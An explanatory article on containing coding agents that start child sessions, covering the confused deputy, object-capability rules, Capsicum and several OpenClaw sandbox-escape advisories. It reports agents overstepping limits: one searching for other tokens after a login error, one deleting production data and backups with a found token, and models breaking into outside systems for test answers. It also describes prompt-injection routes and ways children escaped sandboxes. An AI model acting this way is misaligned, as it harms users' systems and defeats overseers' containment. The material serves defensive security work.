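# Containing coding agents that start their own sessions: object capabilities, scoped tokens and the record of sandbox failures

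## Agent sessions, the sessions they start, and the credentials they hold

A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and changes software using a shell, a file system and other tools, with a person checking its work only now and then. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. An agent platform is the software that runs such agents and connects them to tools and accounts. A session is one run of an agent, with its own history, tools and permissions. A session can start other sessions, and many may run at the same time on one platform, some with credentials for a company's source code or cloud servers.

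Containment means limiting the damage a session can do once it has stopped serving its user. A single session is usually contained by a restricted environment and a human who approves risky steps. A session that starts other sessions can get around those limits by starting a less restricted session or by using a credential that belongs to another session. Vendors have fixed flaws of both kinds, some of which later came back.

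### The loop, the tools and the sandbox

A model only produces text. The harness is the program that calls the model and carries out its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools into a prompt for the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model replies without a tool call. A single request can take hundreds of rounds. Each new prompt contains the history so far (unless the harness has compressed it into a summary), so a hostile sentence that enters in an early round remains in the prompt in later ones.

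Some of an agent's tools come with the harness, and others come from MCP servers, separate programs that offer tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The agent's code usually runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that may be a process, a container or a virtual machine. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the local Codex sandbox typically confines the agent to the current workspace, with network access off by default, and a separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. This sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from MCP servers run outside it and must enforce their own limits, as Bolin points out.

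### What a child session receives

When one session starts another, the first is the parent and the second is the child. Vendors usually call the child a subagent. Sibling sessions are other sessions on the same platform, often with the same parent.

Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, the manual for its hosted service Claude Managed Agents, lists parallel work, specialised roles and the escalation of hard subtasks to a stronger model as reasons to delegate. Delegation also helps with long tasks, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. A child session can read ten thousand lines of test logs and return a paragraph. OpenAI's *Subagents* gives the example of a code review with six child sessions, one each for security, code quality, bugs, race conditions, unreliable tests and maintainability.

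Platforms cap the size of these families. Codex allows one level of children by default and six open threads at a time. Claude Code allows five levels, and Managed Agents allows one level with at most 25 child threads. The caps limit cost and runaway delegation, but they don't restrict what any one child may do, which depends on the files, environment, tokens and tool policy it gets.

Agents often share files. On Managed Agents, all the agents in a group share one sandbox, one file system and one set of stored credentials, and only their conversations are separate. (Anthropic calls the group a session and each member a thread; each thread is a session in the sense defined above.) Threads on Qoder, another agent platform, also share a sandbox and file system. In Claude Code, a child starts in its parent's working directory, though a developer can give it a separate copy of the repository.

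According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, if that separate copy disappeared while the child was running, the child's commands could run in the parent's files. Version 2.1.203 of Claude Code made such commands fail, but only if they landed in the directory from which the user had launched the program. Commands that landed elsewhere in the same repository still ran until version 2.1.210.

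Environment variables are named values that a process passes to the programs it starts, and developers often keep access tokens in them. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) shows a configuration that passes only seven variables to the programs Codex runs. One is a token for the error-tracking service Sentry, and the user has to switch off a filter that would otherwise remove it. NVIDIA recommends injecting secrets in a way that never shares them with the agent.

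Most credentials that agent sessions hold are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A token's scope is the list of actions and resources it is valid for, which can be as narrow as reading one repository or as broad as everything the account holder can do. A child session with a copy of its parent's token has the token's whole scope, even if its task requires only a small part of it.

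A Claude Code child inherits all its parent's tools unless its definition narrows them, and it starts with the parent's permission settings. A Codex child inherits the parent's sandbox policy, including any looser settings the user chose during the session, even if the child's own configuration file has different defaults. That file can also set a sandbox mode, which four of the six example agents in OpenAI's manual set to read-only. Inheritance alone keeps a child from exceeding its parent's access but doesn't narrow it, so a child that only needs to read logs gets everything its parent had.

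### Two failures, two rules

In the first failure, a session starts a child session that can do more than its parent can. The matching rule is that a child's authority must not exceed its parent's. A program's authority is everything it can cause to happen, directly or through other programs.

Taken literally, this rule could never fail, because a parent can always ask its child to act and so has the child's authority too. It is more useful to compare the child with the limits that a user or operator set for the parent. The rule then fails when a child has powers that nobody meant the parent to command. In one of Anthropic's examples for Managed Agents, a lead agent without access to the code-hosting service GitHub delegates to a researcher that has it. Claude Code likewise lets a developer connect a child to MCP servers that the main conversation lacks. Neither is a flaw, since the developer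 grants the access on purpose. But the lead agent can still act on GitHub through the researcher, so its own list of tools understates its authority.

In the second failure, a session reads or uses a sibling's files, messages or token. The rule is that a session has no access to a sibling unless someone with the right to grant it has done so. Such grants can be sensible. In Claude Code's agent teams, for example, a lead session assigns work to teammates that message one another directly. Ordinary children can also message each other if they have the tool for it, but Anthropic sets two limits: no message from an agent counts as the user's approval of a pending request, and no message can change a child's permission settings. A narrow channel with limits like these is much easier to reason about than a shared file system where every sibling can read the others' files.

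The security organisation OWASP puts both failures under one heading in its list of the ten main risks for agents. Astrix's *The OWASP Agentic Top 10 Just Dropped* lists the entry as "Identity & Privilege Abuse", which can happen through inherited or cached credentials, delegated permissions, or trust between agents.

### How a session becomes compromised

A session is compromised when its actions no longer serve its user. One cause is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in a file, web page or message and wrongly follows it as an instruction. A child session can be uncompromised when its parent starts it and become compromised partway through because of something it read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explicitly addresses this case.

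Models have become much harder to fool this way. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. For the later Opus 5, an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic found no successes across 72 scenarios, each run ten times. But Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* recounts that in August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published attacks that worked in three or four runs out of five. Those samples are tiny, and Rehberger warned against reading them as a general success rate. Still, an attacker needs only one route that works, so the absence of successful attacks in a fixed set of scenarios is weak grounds for giving a session powerful credentials.

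The other cause is the agent's own effort to finish its task, with no attacker involved. In one entry from Anthropic's internal log of agents that overstepped, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a far more serious case, in which models under evaluation broke into outside systems to find their test answers. Most of these models were meant to work in isolation from one another.

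A defence that looks for hostile text will miss an agent like the one with the login error, because there is no hostile text to find. Classifiers that evaluate actions do better, though the one in Claude Code let through 17% of a set of 52 real oversteps. Human approval is less reliable than it sounds, since users accept about 93% of permission prompts. Attacks can also come through the user. In an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting in a malicious prompt, and Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concludes that a hard boundary has to come first, because a credential that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or the model.

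### Isolation and authorization

Isolation limits where code runs and what it can touch on the machine, while authorization determines what its credentials permit it to do elsewhere. The software company Permit.io argues in *Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization* that developers have worked hard on isolation and then relied on it to handle authorization too. Even a perfectly isolated agent can publish a package or change a protected branch if it has a token that allows this. NHI Mgmt Group's *Coding agent sandboxing does not solve authority isolation* adds that an agent can also get authority from browser cookies, cloud logins and connected MCP tools, beyond the tokens a developer remembers handing over.

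Permit.io sells authorization software, so its emphasis is unsurprising, but incidents support it. NHI Mgmt Group cites the company PocketOS, where a coding agent found an over-privileged token for the hosting service Railway in the codebase and used it to delete the production data and its backups in nine seconds. The agent did not need to escape any containment. A sandbox without network access would have stopped the deletion, but an agent that deploys software needs the network.

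Narrow tokens also fail without isolation, because a session with a harmless token can still do damage if it can read a sibling's powerful one from a shared disk. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that whoever holds a stolen token may be able to start new, unrestricted sessions. In that case, the sibling failure becomes the parent-and-child failure.

### Three sessions and a hostile dependency

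Suppose a planning session has write access to one code repository and must prepare a new release of its software. It starts a testing session to run the tests and a publishing session to post the release in the same repository. The software depends on a package written by strangers. Someone has planted instructions in that package's files, and the testing session reads them.

Under the two rules, and with no more access than each job needs, the sessions should be able to reach the following.

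| Session | Files | Network | Repository token | Other sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Its working copy of the repository | The repository's host | Read and write, this repository only | Starts the other two, gives them tasks, reads their reports |
| Testing | A separate copy of the code and its dependencies | None while the tests run | None | Reports to planning; no route to publishing |
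| Publishing | The version chosen for release | The repository's host | Posting releases in this repository, until the job ends | Reports to planning; no route to testing |

Some hosts may not offer a publishing token that narrow, only general write access. The testing row matters most because that session reads strangers' text. Neither it nor any session it starts has a token to steal or a network connection to send one over. It can still waste computing time and damage its own copy of the code.

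It can also include false statements in its report, which the planning session will read. Anthropic notes that a parent that trusts a child's output more than raw tool output opens a new route for injection. Claude Code now scans such reports and flags text that imitates its own system messages, but it removes nothing. A planning session that relied on a false report could approve bad code and ask the publishing session to release it. The publishing session would then be a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Every session would have stayed within its row of the table, though the table does limit the harm to one repository.

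On Managed Agents, three threads in one group would share a file system and stored credentials, so they could not match this table. To keep the rows separate, a developer would have to start with separate groups.

Something similar happened in February 2026 at Cline, the maker of another coding agent. An attacker's text in a bug report reached an AI-powered workflow that had too much authority. Software Mansion lists the case among its postmortems and records the result as a malicious release of Cline's own command-line tool.

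## Hardy's compiler: the confused deputy and the rules of object capabilities

The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold computing time on shared machines. Hardy calls his account of it, *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a nearly true story with inessential details changed. The accident happened around 1977, when operating systems researchers already knew about capabilities. Hardy had thought them neat but unnecessary before the accident changed his mind.

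### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare kept its FORTRAN compiler in a directory named SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy's team had also changed the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

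A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open that file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The access check passed because the compiler had permission to write to BILL, even though the user did not. The compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who had started it and its own licence. Either was enough to open a file, and the compiler had no way to specify which one to use.

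Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to SYSX, and the name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse to write to BILL, but someone would have to edit the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The output code had been correct until Hardy's team added the licence, and to notice the problem they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file. The rule for opening a file didn't help either, since it needed fourteen ANDs and ORs the last time Hardy wrote it down.

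Tymshare then added a system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing which of its two authorities to use. A request to open BILL on the user's authority would now fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority did not involve files.

With capabilities, the operators give the compiler a capability for STAT, and a user who wants debugging output supplies one for the output file. The compiler uses each capability only for its intended purpose. A user without access to BILL cannot supply a capability for it, so the trick fails before the compiler writes anything. The compiler doesn't need file names or an access check that could contain mistakes.

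Unix already has something close to this. A program that opens a file gets a file descriptor, a number that refers to the open file and is valid only within that process. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, repairs the compiler by having the program that launches it open the debugging file and pass on the descriptor. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), find both styles in everyday commands. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two names, and since a user might type any names at all, `cp` needs access to every file the user can reach. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same result, but the shell opens both files first and passes on the descriptors, so `cat` needs nothing else. (On ordinary Unix it gets all the user's access anyway.)

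That surplus access is ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. A coding agent's shell has a lot of it. For example, if a repository token is in an environment variable, many command-line tools will use it automatically, whether the request came from the user's task or from a stranger's package.

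### How a program may get a reference

Miller's 2006 dissertation, *Robust Composition*, gives the object-capability rules in full. An object in this model can be as small as a counter inside a program or as large as a running process, and the rules apply equally well to sessions.

- A program can affect anything outside itself only by sending a message through a reference it holds. It gets no access from the account it runs under, so it has no ambient authority.
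- A program cannot forge a reference, for example by guessing a number or knowing a name.
- A program can obtain a reference by creating the object, in which case it holds the only reference at that moment.
- A program can have a reference from the start, because its creator held that reference and supplied it, or because it was part of the system's initial set-up.
- A program can receive a reference in a message from another program, but only if the sender already has references to both the recipient and the object.

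Miller summarizes the rules of object capabilities as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references joins two groups of programs, neither group can create one.

The earlier example had three sessions, for planning, testing and publishing. The testing session has read the hostile package and now follows the attacker's instructions. The table compares an ordinary set-up, in which all three sessions run under one user account, with one that follows the object-capability rules.

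| What the testing session wants | With ambient authority | Under the object-capability rules |
|---|---|---|
| The repository | Finds the token in the environment or on a shared disk and uses it | Has no reference to the repository, and knowing its name doesn't help |
| The network | Connects to any address the account can reach | Has no connection, because planning supplied none |
| The publishing session | Changes its files, or finds it by name and sends it messages | Cannot reach it unless planning introduces them |
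| A more powerful child session | Asks the platform for one with the account's full access | Can start a child only if planning supplied the means, and can pass on only what it holds |
| A false report to planning | Sends it | Sends it |

The row about child sessions depends on how the platform starts them. Miller calls whatever turns code into a running program a loader. A loader has isolation if the new program gets only the access its creator passes in. The common violation is a "magic name", a name in the program's code that the loader connects to a resource the creator never supplied and so cannot withhold. Unix system calls have this effect because they give a new program access that its parent did not pass to it.

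Agent platforms differ in whether anything can be withheld from a child agent. In Claude Code, a developer can shorten the list of tools that a child inherits. The shared file system and credentials of a Managed Agents group are closer to magic names, because a parent can't withhold them. A shared disk also lets agents bypass the introduction rule. Miller excludes ordinary Java from the model for a similar reason, because Java objects can affect one another through shared variables without holding references to each other.

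### Attenuation, revocation and confinement

A plain reference gives full and permanent use of an object. To give less, a program creates a second object that forwards some requests and refuses the rest, then passes on a reference to that object instead, a technique called attenuation. *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, 2017) gives the example of a wrapper that lets untrusted code read a memory cell but not change it. Similarly, the planning session could wrap its repository access in an object that accepts only requests to post a release, and give the publishing session the wrapper. The publishing session could make a narrower wrapper for a child session, but never a wider one. Some cryptographic tokens allow similar narrowing without a forwarding object.

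Revocation also works by forwarding. In a design that Redell published in 1974, the planning session would create two linked objects, a forwarder and a switch, then give the forwarder to the publishing session and keep the switch. When the job ended, it would turn the forwarder off. The publishing session and any child that had received a copy would still hold their references, but the forwarder would no longer pass on their messages.

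Miller points out that the forwarder helps only if the object behind it never gives its users a direct reference to itself. A service whose replies contained fresh credentials would defeat the forwarder. Miller's remedy is a membrane, which also wraps every reference that crosses in either direction and can revoke them all at once. It doesn't wrap plain data, because nobody can revoke what a program has already read.

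Lampson posed the older problem of confinement in 1973, asking how to run an untrusted program without letting it leak the data it works on. Miller compares such a program to a calculator from a manufacturer the buyer doesn't trust. The buyer can see that no wires come out of the box, so the financial figures typed into it stay there. In software, the manufacturer supplies only code, and the buyer supplies every reference that the running program starts with. The planning session can confine the testing session in the same way. The stranger's package supplies the code, and the planning session supplies a copy of the repository and a way to report back.

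The method works only on programs that the buyer starts, because a service that is already running may have connections nobody can see. Planning could not confine the tests this way if it sent the code to a shared test server instead. The method also covers only overt channels, the ones the system provides for communication, and not leaks through side effects such as timing.

### Three objections to capabilities

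By 2003 many security researchers believed that capabilities offered nothing new or had fatal gaps. Miller, Yee and Shapiro replied to three such beliefs.

The claim that capabilities are equivalent to access control lists rests on Lampson's access matrix, a table with a row for each program or user and a column for each resource. An access list is a column of the table and a list of capabilities is a row, so they seem to hold the same information. Miller and colleagues answer that the table is a snapshot and omits the rules by which access changes. In practice, access lists name user accounts, because nobody could update them every time a program starts or stops, so all the programs under one account get the same access. This difference is only one of practice, since Lampson's original proposal allowed for separate processes. A more fundamental difference is that under access lists, a program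 names a resource in one way and gets permission for it in another. A user without permission could therefore name BILL and have the compiler's permission apply to it.

Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote in 2001 that revocation is infeasible if capabilities are unforgeable references, although Redell had described a way to do it, the forwarder, 27 years earlier. They are right that nobody can take away the reference itself, but the access it gives through a forwarder can be ended. Miller and Shapiro attribute the disagreement to a confusion between authority and the narrower idea of permission, which covers only what a program can access directly. They concede that forwarders have a drawback. Karger and Herbert had proposed giving security officers a list of everyone with access to a compromised object, and that list would omit a program that reaches the object through a forwarder. An investigator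 who wanted to know what a compromised session could reach would have the same problem.

The objection about confinement had the most influence. Karger wrote of capability systems' "fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem", and others relied on Boebert's 1984 argument. In Boebert's example, a program with low clearance has a capability for writing to a low-security file and stores it in that file. A program with high clearance can read the file, so it obtains the capability and can use it to write secrets where anyone can read them.

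This works if capabilities can go wherever data can go. They can't in KeyKOS, EROS and the programming language E, which distinguish capabilities from data. Permission to read a file's data in these systems does not include permission to take capabilities out of it. Shapiro and Weber formally verified in 2000 that separate controls of this kind can enforce confinement. Karger also acknowledged that KeyKOS had achieved confinement, eight pages after the sentence about fundamental inability.

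So the replies succeed for object capabilities. But Miller and colleagues accept that the objections about revocation and confinement are true of capabilities that work like copyable keys, which a holder can give to anyone. The bearer tokens that most agent sessions hold are closer to these keys, since they can pass through a log, a shared disk or a session's report like any other text. Narrowing a token's scope limits what a thief can do with it, but to confine the token, the platform has to keep it out of the sandbox or control every channel between sessions.

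### Capability systems in use

Hardy had worried that capabilities would use up most of a machine's storage. But they replaced so many other mechanisms that his company's systems, including the operating system KeyKOS, performed well and were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists. EROS, a later research system, showed that revocation need not be slow, because the system could cache the extra steps that forwarders add. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) cites seL4 as a current capability system with formal verification.

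Those systems were built on capabilities from the start. Capsicum adds them to Unix, and it is the closest match to the problem of parent and child sessions. In *Capsicum* (2010), Watson, Anderson and colleagues describe a "capability mode" that a process can enter. The process then loses access to global namespaces such as the file system and has to work through the descriptors it holds. All its descendants inherit the mode, and none can leave it. If a process derives a new capability from one it holds, the new capability's rights must be a subset of the old one's.

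Putting the network tool tcpdump in a Capsicum sandbox took only about ten lines of code, and the Chromium browser took about 100. System calls that used capabilities were only a few percent slower. Watson and colleagues put the ban on global file access in the one kernel function that handles all path lookups, instead of filtering individual system calls. The ban therefore covered a case that a filter could easily miss. A call that runs a program from a file descriptor appears to need no path, but it can make the kernel open a second file by its path.

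Hardy warned that adding capabilities to traditional mechanisms can combine the disadvantages of both. Capsicum suggests that a mixture can work, though it protects only programs that developers have adapted to it. A similar approach can work inside a single program. Endo, a framework for JavaScript plugins, uses a restricted form of the language called Hardened JavaScript. The companies Agoric and MetaMask use Hardened JavaScript in production to sandbox third-party plugins and smart contracts.

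### Attacks that capabilities do not stop

Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016) that capabilities, though a neat solution to Hardy's problem, don't prevent all confused deputy attacks.

They defined a small programming language in which every memory location has an owner and every piece of code runs at some level of authority. Code may write to a location only if its level is at least as high as the owner's. They then gave the language two sets of rules. Under the access control rules, the system checks each write when it happens. The capability rules instead prevent code from ever obtaining a write reference it has no right to use.

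Both versions prevent unauthorised writes, but access control is strictly more permissive. It allows every step that the capability rules allow, and some that they forbid. Suppose a program may write to location A but not to location B, and it stores a reference to B inside A. Access control allows this because the program has written only to A. The capability rules stop it because the program may not hold a write reference to B at all. Access control therefore lets some programs run that the capability rules stop, including Hardy's compiler.

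Rajani and colleagues also gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused-deputy attacks. Suppose an attacker can insert any commands at one point in a program, and let H′(r) be the value in location r when the program ends. The program is free of such attacks if, for all possible commands and every location r that the attacker wants to change, at least one of these conditions holds:

- The attacker has no control: H′(r) would be the same whatever commands the attacker had inserted.
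- The attacker needs no deputy: commands running with the attacker's authority alone could have put the value H′(r) in r.

Hardy's case fails both conditions under access control. The final contents of BILL depend on what the user submits, and the user could not have written them directly. The capability rules stop the attack, because the user can never obtain a reference to BILL to pass to the compiler.

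Object capabilities don't stop an attack in which the deputy already has the reference and the attacker influences how it is used. In one example, the deputy copies an attacker-controlled value into a protected location, much as a web server might pass hostile input to a database. In another, the deputy writes either 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a flag that the attacker can set. In a third, a reference to a protected location is already stored in memory that the attacker can write to, and the deputy uses that reference to store the attacker's value.

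Capabilities prevent every attack if neither the deputy's code nor the starting memory contains a reference to any protected location the attacker wants to change. But a deputy usually exists because it has access that its users lack. Rajani and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

Their alternative is to track provenance. The system labels each value by the least trusted source that influenced it, and refuses to write a low-labeled value to a protected location. If the labels also record influence through branches, such as the choice between 41 and 42, the method prevents every confused-deputy attack in their language. It has more run-time overhead and blocks some harmless programs.

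The earlier false test report fits the case of the flag almost exactly, because the testing session controls the decision without using the release capability. Full provenance tracking would block that release, but it would also block every release that depended on test results, which would defeat the purpose of testing. Rajani and colleagues let a programmer mark a step as endorsed, meaning that the outside influence is intentional. In Hardy's case, for instance, a user's bill should depend on the program the user submits. Their definition no longer covers an endorsed step, so the programmer has to make sure by other means that it is safe.

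### When the deputy is a language model

Hardy's repaired compiler always sends statistics to the operators' file and debugging output to the user's file, because a programmer fixed those choices in its code. A language model makes such choices anew each time, from a prompt that may contain both the user's request and a stranger's text. Miller and colleagues pointed out in 2003 that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confusion but doesn't guarantee it, because the deputy still has to keep track of which authority is for which purpose. A planning session may hold one capability for editing code and a separate one for requesting releases, and still misuse either one by following instructions in a hostile report.

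In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. SQL injection, in which hostile input to a website becomes a database command, has a dependable fix because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no such boundary. David C therefore recommends safeguards outside the model that limit its actions no matter what it reads.

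Semgrep, a security company, proposes capabilities as that safeguard. An agent connected to email, a database and a shell normally has all three available for every task, so a hostile email can lead to a shell command. Under Semgrep's proposal, an agent that has to summarise some reports would request permission to read one folder for a few minutes. If a report contained an instruction to delete files and the agent tried to follow it, the server would refuse. This works well when the agent makes its request before it reads anything hostile. After that, it could request more access, and the protection would depend on the policy or person that decides whether to grant it. Semgrep also promises "no confused deputies", which is more than Rajani and colleagues' result allows. Several research groups have since designed capability systems for agents that delegate.

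David C takes a stricter rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The testing session in the example already complies, since it has no more access than the package's author should have. The rule is harder to apply to the planning session, which would lose its write access to the repository once it read a report that the hostile package may have shaped.

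Planning could keep its access if the report were too narrow to carry instructions. Miller and Shapiro answer Boebert by describing a one-way channel that passes only whole numbers, not capabilities. A testing session behind such a channel could report only how many tests had failed. It could still falsely report zero, so planning would need evidence from another source to support the release.

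## OpenClaw: child sessions that escaped their parents' restrictions

OpenClaw is an open-source agent platform that people install on their own computer or server and message through apps such as WhatsApp, Slack and Discord. Its agents can run shell commands, work with files, send messages and start coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. A central program called the gateway connects the agents to the chat apps and starts their sessions.

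In March 2026 the OpenClaw project published four advisories about sessions that could get past a sandbox or interfere with other sessions, and a fifth followed in the summer. OpenClaw has had many more advisories, 470 of which researchers have studied, but these five cover failures both between parent and child sessions and between sibling sessions.

### How OpenClaw restricts an agent and starts a child

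An operator can set up several agents on one gateway, each with its own workspace, tools and sandbox. OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend* lists three sandbox modes: all sessions are sandboxed, all except the agent's main session are, or none are, which is the default. If an operator turns sandboxing on, the default sandbox is a Docker container without network access.

OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools* gives the example of a personal assistant and a family bot on the same gateway. The assistant runs directly on the host machine and can use every tool. The family bot answers a WhatsApp group from inside a container, where it can only read files and reply in the current conversation.

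OpenClaw filters tool permissions through eight layers of policy, and each layer can remove tools but can't restore one that an earlier layer removed. This is attenuation, and it limits the harm a mistake can do. An agent's own sandbox setting, however, replaces the gateway's default and can be either looser or stricter.

An OpenClaw session starts a child session with the `sessions_spawn` tool. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference*, the child can run as a different agent if the operator allows it. The parent can also choose the child's runtime. The native runtime keeps the child inside OpenClaw, while the Agent Client Protocol (ACP) hands the task to an external harness such as Claude Code. OpenClaw runs ACP sessions on the host, outside its own sandbox, and the external harness applies its own permissions there. Both the choice of agent and the choice of runtime turned out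 to let a child escape the sandbox.

The table lists the five advisories. A CVE number comes from the international catalogue of vulnerabilities and a GHSA number from GitHub's.

| Advisory | What a session could do | Affected versions | Fixed version | Advisory date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-32048 | Start an unsandboxed child | Up to 2026.2.26 | 2026.3.1 | 2 March |
| GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3 | Start an external harness on the host | Up to 2026.3.1 | 2026.3.2 | 3 March |
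| CVE-2026-32918 | Read or change the state of a parent or sibling | Up to 2026.3.8 | 2026.3.11 | 13 March |
| CVE-2026-32915 | Steer or stop a sibling | Up to 2026.3.8 | 2026.3.11 | 13 March |
| GHSA-6c4r-g249-wv3c | Learn where the workspace is on the host | Before 2026.4.26 | 2026.4.26 | 2 July |

### Sandboxed parents with unsandboxed children

Suppose an operator has a sandboxed agent that reads messages from strangers, and lets it delegate work to an unsandboxed assistant. Before version 2026.3.1, OpenClaw did not compare the child's sandboxing with its parent's, so a child that ran as the assistant ran without a sandbox. According to GCVE's *GHSA-P7GR-F84W-HQG5* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory for CVE-2026-32048, OpenClaw now rejects the request if the parent is sandboxed and the child would not be.

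That fix did not cover ACP. GitHub's *OpenClaw* (2026) explains that the native runtime enforced sandbox inheritance but ACP had no equivalent check, so a sandboxed session could still start an external harness on the host. Version 2026.3.1, dated 2 March, was the newest release when the maintainers assessed the ACP report, so anyone who had just updated to fix CVE-2026-32048 was still vulnerable. Version 2026.3.2, which fixed the ACP flaw, was available by the next day.

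OpenClaw now refuses every ACP request from a sandboxed session. It also refuses any ACP request that requires a sandbox, because ACP cannot provide one. The maintainers also stopped advertising the blocked option in the instructions that sandboxed models receive.

A third route remained, through the chat command that also starts an ACP session. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27646* (2026) records that this command did not apply the check that now protected the tool. If the operator had enabled ACP, a sender with permission to use a sandboxed session could therefore start a harness on the host. In 2026.3.7, which GitHub lists as the fixed version, the maintainers put the check in one function shared by the tool and the command, and added tests for it.

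Even then, ACP children did not inherit all the restrictions they should have. OSV's *CVE-2026-44997* (2026) describes children that escaped the limits on how deeply sessions could nest, how many children they could have, which sessions they could control and which agents they could start. Version 2026.4.22 fixed this.

All these flaws break the rule that a child's authority must not exceed its parent's. They all arose because each route for starting a child needed its own code to look up the parent's restrictions. Capsicum, the Unix capability system, avoids this because the kernel passes a process's restrictions to all its descendants. The shared function in 2026.3.7 comes closer to this, but it protects only the routes that call it.

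### A session key that proved nothing

OpenClaw's `session_status` tool reports what a session is doing and which model it uses, and can also change the model. The caller identifies the session with a session key. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-32918* (2026), the tool would accept a key from a sandboxed child session even if the key belonged to a session outside the sandbox's scope. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-27300 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) adds that the child could read a parent's or sibling's data and, in affected releases, change that session's saved choice of model.

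An OpenClaw child could name its parent's session, and the gateway, which has access to every session, carried out the request. Hardy's compiler failed in much the same way.

OpenClaw already had rules about which sessions a caller could see. In February it tightened them for the tools that list sessions, read their history and send them messages, as OSV's *GHSA-6hf3-mhgc-cm65* (2026) records. The status tool did not enforce these rules until version 2026.3.11, in which it checks visibility before it reads or changes anything.

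The fix was incomplete. The status tool also accepted a session ID, a different name for the same session, and OpenClaw converted the ID to a key only after some of the visibility checks. GitHub's *session_status sessionId resolution bypasses sandboxed session-tree visibility* lists versions 2026.3.11 to 2026.3.24 as affected, so this flaw was present in the release that fixed the earlier one. OpenClaw now checks visibility after the conversion. (The advisory gives both 2026.3.25 and 2026.3.28 as the first fixed version.)

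OSV's *GHSA-fwjq-xwfj-gv75* (2026) describes another gap, where calls from unsandboxed sessions skipped the shared visibility check. The maintainers confirmed the gap but called it narrow because it affected only sessions of the same agent.

### A child with its parent's control over siblings

A leaf is a session at the lowest permitted level, with no children. OpenClaw's leaves still had the tool that parents use to control their children. OSV's *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (2026) explains that when a leaf used this tool, the gateway checked the target against the scope of the leaf's parent, when it should have checked whether the target was one of the leaf's own descendants. A leaf could therefore target any session in that scope except itself, including its siblings.

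A leaf with few tools could therefore stop a sibling or give it new instructions, which the sibling would carry out with its own, broader tools. In the earlier software release example, the testing session could have told the publishing session what to release without having access to the repository token.

The gateway and the sibling were both confused deputies. The gateway used the parent's authority for a request that came from the child, and the sibling then used its own tools on behalf of a session that lacked them. Checking the sibling's tool calls would not have helped much, since each call would have been within the sibling's policy.

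Version 2026.3.11 removes the control tool from leaf sessions by default. It also rejects requests to steer or stop any session that isn't the caller's descendant. If an operator gives the tool back to a leaf, this second check still protects the leaf's siblings. But OSV's *CVE-2026-35662* (2026) shows that the tool's action for sending messages lacked a similar check until 2026.3.22, so a leaf could still message sessions outside its scope.

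### A path in the child's prompt

The fifth flaw leaked information to the child but gave it no new power to act. According to GitLab's *GHSA-6c4r-g249-wv3c* (2026), when a sandboxed parent started a child, OpenClaw could include the workspace's real host path in the child's prompt. Miggo's *GHSA-6c4r-g249-wv3c* adds that related memory context could also reach the child, depending on how the operator configured OpenClaw.

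Version 2026.4.26 fixed the leak. OpenClaw's version numbers roughly follow the calendar, so the fix probably came out weeks before the public heard of the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-53826* (2026), the catalogue entry for the flaw, is dated 12 June, and the advisory is dated July.

Neither of the two rules quite covers this case. A sandboxed child that knows the path still can't open the files there. But a sandbox should also hide details of the host, and a path can reveal a user name or project name.

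### What a capability design would have prevented

A capability design would have prevented the status-tool flaw. Under object-capability rules, a reference both names a session and permits its use, so a child without a reference to its parent would have nothing to pass to the tool. The design would also have prevented the later flaw with session IDs, which depended on naming a session being separate from checking permission to use it. The references must be unforgeable, so just renaming the existing keys "capabilities" would not prevent either flaw.

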